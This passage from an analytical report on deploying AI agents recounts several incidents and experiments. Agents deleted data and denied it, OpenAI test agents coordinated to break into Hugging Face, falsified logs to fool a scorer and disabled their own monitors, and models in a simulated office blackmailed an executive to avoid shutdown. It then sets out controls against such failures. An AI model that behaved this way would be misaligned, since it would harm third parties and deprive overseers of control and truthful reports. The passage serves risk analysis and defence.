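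Withholding promotion wouldn't have worked much better. By the eighth day Lemkin had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", though he still seemed positive about the tool overall. The complaints were ample reason to reduce the agent's access, but he had no setting for doing that. SaaStr later recommended graduated autonomy, which would have helped Lemkin if Replit had supported it. It would not have helped Crane without better control of credentials, because his agent found its extra access in a file rather than getting it through promotion.

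Supervisors also assume that an employee will stop when told to. Wang and colleagues recount how a director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her email in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Ending the process worked because it did not depend on the model, which received her commands as more text to process.

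The comparison with employees can mislead a company about its legal position too. *Agentic AI*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, explains that an employer is generally not liable for a worker who goes off "on a frolic of their own". A company may not have that defence if its agent deletes a client's records against explicit instructions. Mallesons points out that AI agents are not employees in law and that Australian courts have yet to give specific guidance on them. It advises organisations to assume that they will be liable.

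## Agents that knowingly break rules

The database was already gone when Jason Lemkin asked Replit's agent why it had ignored his freeze. What an agent writes before it acts is much better evidence of whether it knew it was breaking a rule than what it says afterwards. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators examined a large amount of the reasoning agents had written before acting and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

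### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent is given a target program and told about one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Agents were told that any other route would count as failure. But the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the named flaw can't be used to break in.

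OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone, and let some run for days. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, many about how to cheat the program that would score their work. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help break into the company.

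About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board at the time and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have helped only briefly.

OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, by which time agents were also breaking into its own research systems. It connected the two events the next day.

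Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
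| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so many of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They attacked another company's servers without improving their scores.

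### What the agents wrote about the rules

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators ran an automated check on between 10 and 30 transcripts to see how common such statements were. They found strong evidence that agents often recognised that what they or others were doing was unintended. No agent in the sample concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. The sample was small, but the results and the instructions together make it unlikely that the agents misunderstood the task.

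Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. It saw that another agent was probably uploading harmful data to Hugging Face, judged this malicious and stayed out. Three others were involved in a break-in but held back from some actions. One found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's running machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but kept using the stolen credentials. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and put the idea to the board, but dropped it after the third vetoed it as social engineering.

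OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes two agents that declined to join the attack, one of which called it "clearly unethical". It also shows how easily such objections could be overcome. One agent stopped because its instructions did not cover harming outside systems. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

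Hardly any of the agents considered telling a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases where an agent considered it and none where an agent tried. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user." and did not look for anyone else to notify. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

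This is a serious problem for the employee model, which relies partly on colleagues to report wrongdoing. If 700 employees planned a burglary over several days, somebody would very likely tell the police or at least the boss. The agents were mostly copies of one model and probably shared its blind spots, so having many of them offered little protection.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of agents' actions. These were all small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of plans to deceive people, although a few agents wrote innocent-sounding descriptions for harmful submissions to Hugging Face.

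### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine. The agreed questions did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report before publication. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried that a report like theirs could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced their drafting. This candour makes the report more credible, but it also suggests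 that relying on a company's cooperation can affect what investigators write.

On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the agents' activity on the board. On their third, they had about 1,300, covering a little over 90%. They discovered that agents had successfully falsified records only after getting this larger set, so their report would have missed the falsification if OpenAI had not invited them back.

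The three investigators could not read all the text in the larger set, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to find and summarise the relevant passages. It made mistakes, some of which they did not notice for a while, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's submission to Hugging Face was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

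An agent's written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of its later Astra model revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. If that continues, investigators will find it harder to tell a knowing breach from a mistake, and a company may have to judge an agent mainly by what it did.

### Nineteen published cases and a lawsuit

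OpenAI has since begun to publish other incidents under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports the first batch. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". The phrase suggests rebellion, though an agent might also delete an instruction because it interfered with a task.

By mid-October the total had reached 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

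Information Age reported in November that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". For the people whose records the portal holds, the three-month delay may be as worrying as the breach, because nobody outside OpenAI could check what the agent had seen.

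The 19 cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI chooses what to publish and does not report how many tasks its agents attempted. They also do not show that OpenAI's agents are worse than others, since a company that discloses more will look worse than one that discloses less. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

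The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two more recent cases from ordinary internal coding jobs. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was fixing a testing system and switched off its security alerts. OpenAI had instructed the agent not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial.

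The first agent may have read the ban on messages as permission to disable anything that might send one, which would be a foolish attempt to obey. The second case is harder to excuse. The agent may have copied the code without noticing that the monitor was missing, in which case its denial was false but not a lie, or it may have known the monitor was missing. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and had not decided whether the cause was excessive zeal in following instructions or a tendency to evade monitoring. The answer also matters to OpenAI's customers, because GPT-6 Astra is the model it chose for dots, its always-on assistants.

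California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on this, but OpenAI's own account includes evidence for both sides. The agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, which helps the company's case. But in late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was doing the same, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped.

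OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on those warnings. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have".

### Blackmail in a simulated office

Before these incidents, people who worried about disloyal agents relied largely on experiments for evidence. The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email read that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Other messages revealed that he was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him.

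Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but went ahead anyway. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the rates, but not to zero.

Critics reasonably objected that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had put the compromising messages in front of the model and left it few other ways to pursue its goal. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such case in real use. The 96% rate came from a situation built to provoke blackmail, so it is very weak evidence of how often an office agent would attempt it.

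The result is also harder to interpret because the models sometimes suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test. Its beliefs were not assigned at random, so whatever made it suspicious may also have changed how it behaved. The lower rate therefore does not establish that the experiment understated the danger.

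Anthropic later reported that its Claude models from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onward no longer blackmail anyone in this test. This is progress on the behaviour tested, although a famous test is easier for models to recognise and for developers to train for. The test also covers a different failure from ExploitGym, because the executive's email agent faced a threat to its existence, while ExploitGym's agents faced a task they could not finish. A model that never blackmails anyone in this test could still behave as ExploitGym's agents did.

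### Hostility, persistence or loyalty

The Hugging Face transcripts contain little evidence that the agents wanted to harm their deployer, as the word "adversary" would suggest. The agents' stated aims concerned their scores, and they rarely reasoned about how to deceive people. Some declined harmful actions they could have taken. However, the evidence stops on 13 July, and the investigators did not examine the following six days, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems.

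Persistence fits better. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. From these figures, the relative chance that an unsolved task came up, compared with one of the other 700, was

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Agents that got stuck but had plenty of time kept looking for another way, and their methods got worse as they went on.

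Training seems to have encouraged this rule-breaking. OpenAI describes an agent that had to save a social media post showing a particular time, but the interface had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time. The training system counted the task as complete and rewarded the agent. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

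Persistence at a task does not explain why agents damaged their own chances to help others. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results might help the rest. One hesitated to give up the lot of working time it had left, but others urged it to go ahead and it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, then tried to delay, and gave in after a second agent pressed it to keep its promise.

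Many of the agents that volunteered to sacrifice themselves thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so their sacrifices are weaker evidence of loyalty than they appear. In the busiest hour, only 21 of 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and believes that the habit carried over to the improvised board. An agent with that training might follow a stranger's message because it resembles a teammate's instruction.

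The most plausible account combines the two. Impossible tasks and long running times led agents to the board, and a trained habit of cooperation turned many separate attempts to cheat into one large attack. Hostility adds little to this explanation, but Hugging Face had to shut out the intruders and replace the credentials whatever the agents' motives were.

Motive matters more to whoever has to prevent the next incident. If agents break rules because they cannot finish a task, the developer can reward them for stopping and saying so, which OpenAI now says it is doing. If they break rules because other agents encourage them, the developer can train them to distrust such messages, and the deployer can keep the agents apart. An agent that accepts "GO" from an unknown sender has much the same weakness as one that follows instructions in a customer's complaint. But if a model were actually hostile,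 training it to report impossible tasks would mostly teach it to imitate good reports.

### From a hacking test to an invoice agent

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that depended on impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. A company whose agent pays invoices might reasonably conclude that it has nothing to worry about, because its agent isn't told to hack anything, runs for minutes rather than days, and has safeguards that the ExploitGym agents lacked.

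OpenAI tested how much those safeguards matter. With the instructions and harness of one of its products, the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell by more than 99%. OpenAI's technical report calls the product ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. Auto-review, the second model that checks Codex's riskier actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. The results are encouraging, but the experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI ran them after it knew what to look for.

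Another case is closer to office work. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. Some of the information was in linked files that the agent could not open because it had no internet access. Nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, but after trying for a long time, it attacked the service that supplied its software packages to try to get online. The attack failed.

An invoice agent will often face a smaller version of the same problem when a purchase order is missing, a supplier's website rejects the login, or the only person who can approve a payment is on holiday. The October cases are also relevant because they arose in everyday coding work. An agent that switched off security alerts after being told not to send chat messages might also switch off payment alerts after being told not to disturb the finance director.

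A rough calculation shows what the size of the risk depends on. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 invoices a day and gets stuck on 1% of them, or 20. Suppose that without product safeguards it would knowingly break a rule in one out of ten of those cases, and that the safeguards reduce this a hundredfold, to one in 1,000. The company should then expect

20 × 0.001 = 0.02

knowing breaches a day, or one every 50 days. The 1% and the one in ten are guesses, and OpenAI measured its hundredfold reduction on hacking tasks, so the true figure could be far lower or somewhat higher. Most breaches would also be much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, because an invoice agent can reach less and has no thousand colleagues to help it.

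The company cannot easily measure how often its agent knowingly breaks rules, but it can count how often the agent gets stuck. Halving that number, for instance by fixing the suppliers' logins, should roughly halve the breaches too. The company can also give the agent someone to tell when it gets stuck. The agent that wrote "No user" was right that no person was waiting for its answer, but an accounts department has people who would want to know that an invoice cannot be paid.

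## Choosing controls for a particular deployment

A company that has an agent pay its invoices can work out how much the agent could pay before someone else has to approve, though it can't know in advance whether the first bad payment will come from planted text, a mistake or the agent knowingly breaking its rules. OpenAI's security guide offers three measures for this kind of assessment, and none depends on why the agent fails.

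### Three measures of what an agent can do

The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm it could cause even if every enforced control works. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision, such as a person's approval.

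Suppose the invoice agent can read 5,000 supplier records, email suppliers, and pay anyone on an approved list up to $500 at a time. Its reachable surface includes all the records, the mailbox and the payment service. Its maximum completed effect is much more than $500 because nobody has to approve each payment. The agent could make 200 payments in an afternoon and send out $100,000. If the payment service also requires a person's approval to exceed $5,000 a day, the agent can pay out at most that much each day on its own.

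The effective blast radius also includes any supplier records the agent could leak in an email it is allowed to send, and further payments of $5,000 if the person keeps approving them without looking.

A team can use these measures to choose controls for each effect separately. OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. Reading one invoice needs little more than a log entry. Changing a supplier's bank details is much more serious, because a wrong change would send every later payment to the wrong account, and the company might not notice until the supplier complained. The company can withhold permission to make that change without first deciding whether it is more worried about fraudsters, careless guesses or disloyalty.

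The measures leave out how likely a failure is. Two agents that can each pay out $5,000 a day have the same maximum payout, even if one reads only internal price lists and the other reads email from strangers. The measures also depend on how well the team knows its own systems. Before PocketOS lost its database, Crane would probably have left out the token later used to delete it when listing his agent's reachable surface, or counted that token only as a way to edit web domains.

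OpenAI would similarly judge an incident's severity by its effective blast radius and what actually changed. A blocked attempt is less serious than a successful one, but it still deserves investigation because the agent may try another route.

### What each control does about each failure

In the table below, "prevents" means the control, if it works, blocks the action no matter what the agent requests. "Limits" means the control makes harm rarer or smaller, and "records" means it helps only after the action has happened.

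| Control | Hijacked agent | Mistake or overreach | Knowing rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions for one task only | Prevents actions outside the task | Prevents actions outside the task | Prevents them, unless the agent finds another credential |
| Sandbox and network rules | Prevents contact with unapproved destinations | Limits damage to what is inside the sandbox | Limits harm, but some agents have escaped |
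| Tracking where data came from, as in CaMeL | Prevents planted text from adding steps | Little effect | Little effect if the planning model breaks the rule |
| Cap on total spending | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Delay before deletion | Limits | Limits | Limits, unless the agent can hide the request |
| Approval by a person | Limits | Limits | Limits, but less if the agent misdescribes the action |
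| Check by another AI model | Limits | Limits | Limits, but perhaps not if the checker is a copy |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | Records | Records | Records |

The first row covers only actions outside the task. Paying a real supplier the wrong amount is within the invoice agent's task, so the company has to rely on controls that limit the harm.

A team that can't tell which kind of failure to expect should start with narrow permissions, spending caps and delays, because these work in much the same way against all three kinds. Data tracking is most useful for an agent that reads a lot of material from strangers. Logs are more useful when combined with a delay. For example, a 48-hour wait before deletion helps only if somebody reads the list of pending deletions.

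### Reviewing a coding agent's changes

OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that may propose a bug fix but not merge it. If the other controls hold, the worst the agent can do to the product without a separate decision to merge is propose a bad change.

The company then has to decide how much to spend on reviewing proposals. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 tasks a month, 2 of its changes are harmful, and each harmful change would cost the company $50,000 if it reached customers. Without review, the expected loss is

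2 × $50,000 = $100,000 a month.

A review that stops 95% of harmful changes cuts their cost from $100,000 a month to $5,000. The reviews take six minutes per change, or 100 hours a month, which costs $10,000 at $100 an hour. The company's total cost is then $15,000 a month.

The review breaks even when the harm it prevents equals its cost. If *H* is the harm from one bad change,

2 × 0.95 × *H* = $10,000,

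so *H* is about $5,300. Below that figure, the company would lose less by accepting the bad changes and repairing the damage.

A 95% success rate is optimistic for a six-minute review by someone who may be tired of reviewing. If reviewers stopped only half of the harmful changes, the break-even point would rise to $10,000, still far below $50,000. The result is more sensitive to how often the agent produces a harmful change, a rate few companies know for their own agents. If the rate were one in 10,000 tasks, reviewing everything would save money only if each harmful change cost more than about $105,000.

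Reviewing fewer changes may also be better value. Reviewing only the 200 changes that touch payments or logins costs $2,000, and if both harmful changes are among them, it prevents as much harm as a full review. The break-even point then falls to about $1,050. Automatic rules raise the break-even point. If a repository rule already blocks one of the two harmful changes for installing an unapproved package, a full review has only one left to find and breaks even at about $10,500.

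These are averages, and an average treats one loss of $5 million the same as a hundred losses of $50,000, even though the single large loss could bankrupt a small company. A company should therefore set its limits with the maximum completed effect in mind, even if the expected loss looks affordable.

### When the reviewer is a copy of the author

A copy of the coding agent can review changes for much less than a person. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that having Claude Opus 4.7 review its own programs added $163 for 1,000 tasks, or about 16 cents each. The tasks were single-file competition problems, so reviewing changes to a large product would cost more.

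An agent that proposes a harmful change may already have judged it acceptable, and a copy reviewing the change may judge it the same way. If the copy repeats that judgement in half of the cases and stops 95% of harmful changes in the other half, it stops 0.5 × 95% = 47.5% overall.

| Reviewer | Harmful changes stopped | Remaining loss | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
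| A person | 95% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| A copy that repeats the author's judgement half the time | 47.5% | $52,500 | $163 | $52,663 |
| A copy that approves every harmful change | 0% | $100,000 | $163 | $100,163 |

The copy in the third row is well worth its $163, but it is a poor replacement for the person. With these figures, the person is the better choice if a harmful change costs more than about $10,400.

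Models vary a lot in how well they review their own work. Claude Opus 4.7 initially got 10 of 116 problems wrong. When it reviewed its programs, it fixed 3 of the failures and broke 3 programs that had worked. GPT-5.5 gained more from reviewing its work, fixing 21 of its 33 failures and breaking 6 working programs.

Switching to a different model for code review doesn't always improve the results. Claude, the stronger programmer, fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failures and broke 5 working programs, but GPT-5.5 fixed only 3 of Claude's failures and broke 13 working programs. None of the reviewers could run the code, though a reviewer in a company normally could.

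In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come as much from using a more capable reviewer as from using a different one.

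A reviewer that rejects too many good changes also wastes developers' time. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. If the parser team's copy also rejected 35% of correct changes, it would send back about 349 good changes a month. At six minutes each, sorting them out would cost about $3,500 in developer time, over 20 times the price of the reviews.

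One proposed remedy is to give the reviewer an external specification to check the code against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. For the parser fix, the reviewer could use the bug report and a list of the files the agent was supposed to change. The argument is sensible, but Song's results lend it little support. Two weaker outside reviewers scored slightly higher without the original requirements, although Song did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

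All three experiments dealt with ordinary errors, so they don't show whether a copy would approve sabotage that it recognised, the case in the table's last row. A company worried about that should use its $163 review to find mistakes and have a person, or a model it has reason to trust more, check the changes that could do the most damage.

### Three deployments compared

The same model can need very different controls depending on its job.

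| Deployment | Worst effect before another decision | Failures to plan for | What would justify looser controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Disclosure of anything it can read, if it has a way to send data out | Hijacking and false answers | Proof that it cannot send data out, or data that is already public |
| Agent that spends money or changes live systems | The largest total payment or change its limits allow | Hijacking, mistakes and overreach, with occasional knowing breaches | A clean record at the current limit, and tested ways to stop the agent and undo its work |
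| Laboratory's internal research agent | Access to other internal systems, or a disabled monitor | All three failures, including agents that cooperate to get around controls | Tests in which agents try to defeat the controls and fail |

A company should check that a read-only assistant can only read. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a new action or destination, and advises blocking the addition until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Some reading tools can also send data, since opening a web address passes that address to whoever runs the site. If the assistant has no way to send anything out, planning for a disloyal agent adds little, because the agent can only mislead the people who read its answers. Those readers should check important answers against the original documents, as they would with any other summary.

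A company whose agent can spend money or change live systems shouldn't assume that the agent will notice when it lacks information. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness. The agents judged proposed actions well but did worse when they had to investigate and act themselves. They often acted before finishing the investigation, and some went ahead even when the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence. They reacted more to a requester's conflicting claim than to missing evidence. An invoice agent might therefore pay without a purchase order, so the payment service should require the order number and check it.

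Average risk ratings are not much help in setting limits for such an agent, because they describe typical actions and a spending limit is meant to guard against the worst one. Anthropic had a model rate the risk of actions by its customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2 and fixes to live websites averaged 3.6, though some of these actions may have been simulations.

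A clean record can justify a higher limit, but only in steps. After 3,000 payments of up to $500 without a serious failure, the rate of such failures is probably below 0.1%, so the expected loss is below 50 cents per payment. If the company raised the limit to $50,000 and the rate stayed the same, the expected loss could reach $50 per payment, and the agent's record contains no payments of that size. OpenAI prefers temporary increases to permanent ones, and wants companies to first confirm that monitoring and recovery still work at the new level.

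Controls are hardest to choose for an AI laboratory. Its research agents need broad access, may work for days in large numbers, and often run on models that nobody has used for long. Staff also have good reasons to supervise the agents less as they improve. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The models may be skilled enough, but a higher success rate is weak evidence that an agent won't tamper with its monitor, and a more skilled agent would also be better at disabling it.

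Telling an agent to get around the controls and seeing whether it can provides more useful evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular tests like this against monitors, communication barriers and human approval. They also suggest testing with and without other agents present, which would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack. If an agent fails even when it tries hard, the laboratory has less need to know its motives. The agent might deliberately hold back, so the laboratory should give it many attempts and count the best one.

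### The official advice and what companies do

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations consider abolishing a repetitive task instead of automating it. Of the three deployments, only a read-only assistant working with non-sensitive documents clearly meets the standard for risk and sensitivity.

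Many agents take actions as well as read information. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. The study measured use by downloads, so the figures may reflect what developers try more than what companies rely on.

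Surveys suggest that many companies have also stopped requiring a person to approve an agent's actions. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, but the drop may partly reflect a different set of respondents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and 49% can audit every action. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit every action.

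The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, commissioned the survey.

Official statistics are less alarming, though they cover AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Two-thirds of those used it only to help people with tasks, and the most common uses were writing, document analysis and search. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI. Only 10% of those, or about 3.5% of all businesses that size, used it extensively. Its list of technologies has no separate entry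 for agents, so the figures don't show how many British firms are following the agencies' advice.

Taken literally, the advice would rule out many of the tasks people buy agents to do. The agencies don't seem to expect everyone to follow it, since the same document explains how to get human approval for high-impact actions. A more practical reading is that a task is low-risk if the agent can't do much harm before another independent decision is made. The parser agent's task would then qualify as long as the agent can only propose changes, even though the code is important. This reading is less useful for sensitive data, because the agent has already read the data by the time a person approves the final email.

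It also raises the question of whether companies that release code on automated checks alone are making a decision independent of the agent. A fixed set of tests that the agent cannot edit does provide an independent decision, but a limited one, because it covers only the faults somebody thought to test for. Tests the agent wrote itself are not independent, and approval by a copy of the agent is hardly better.
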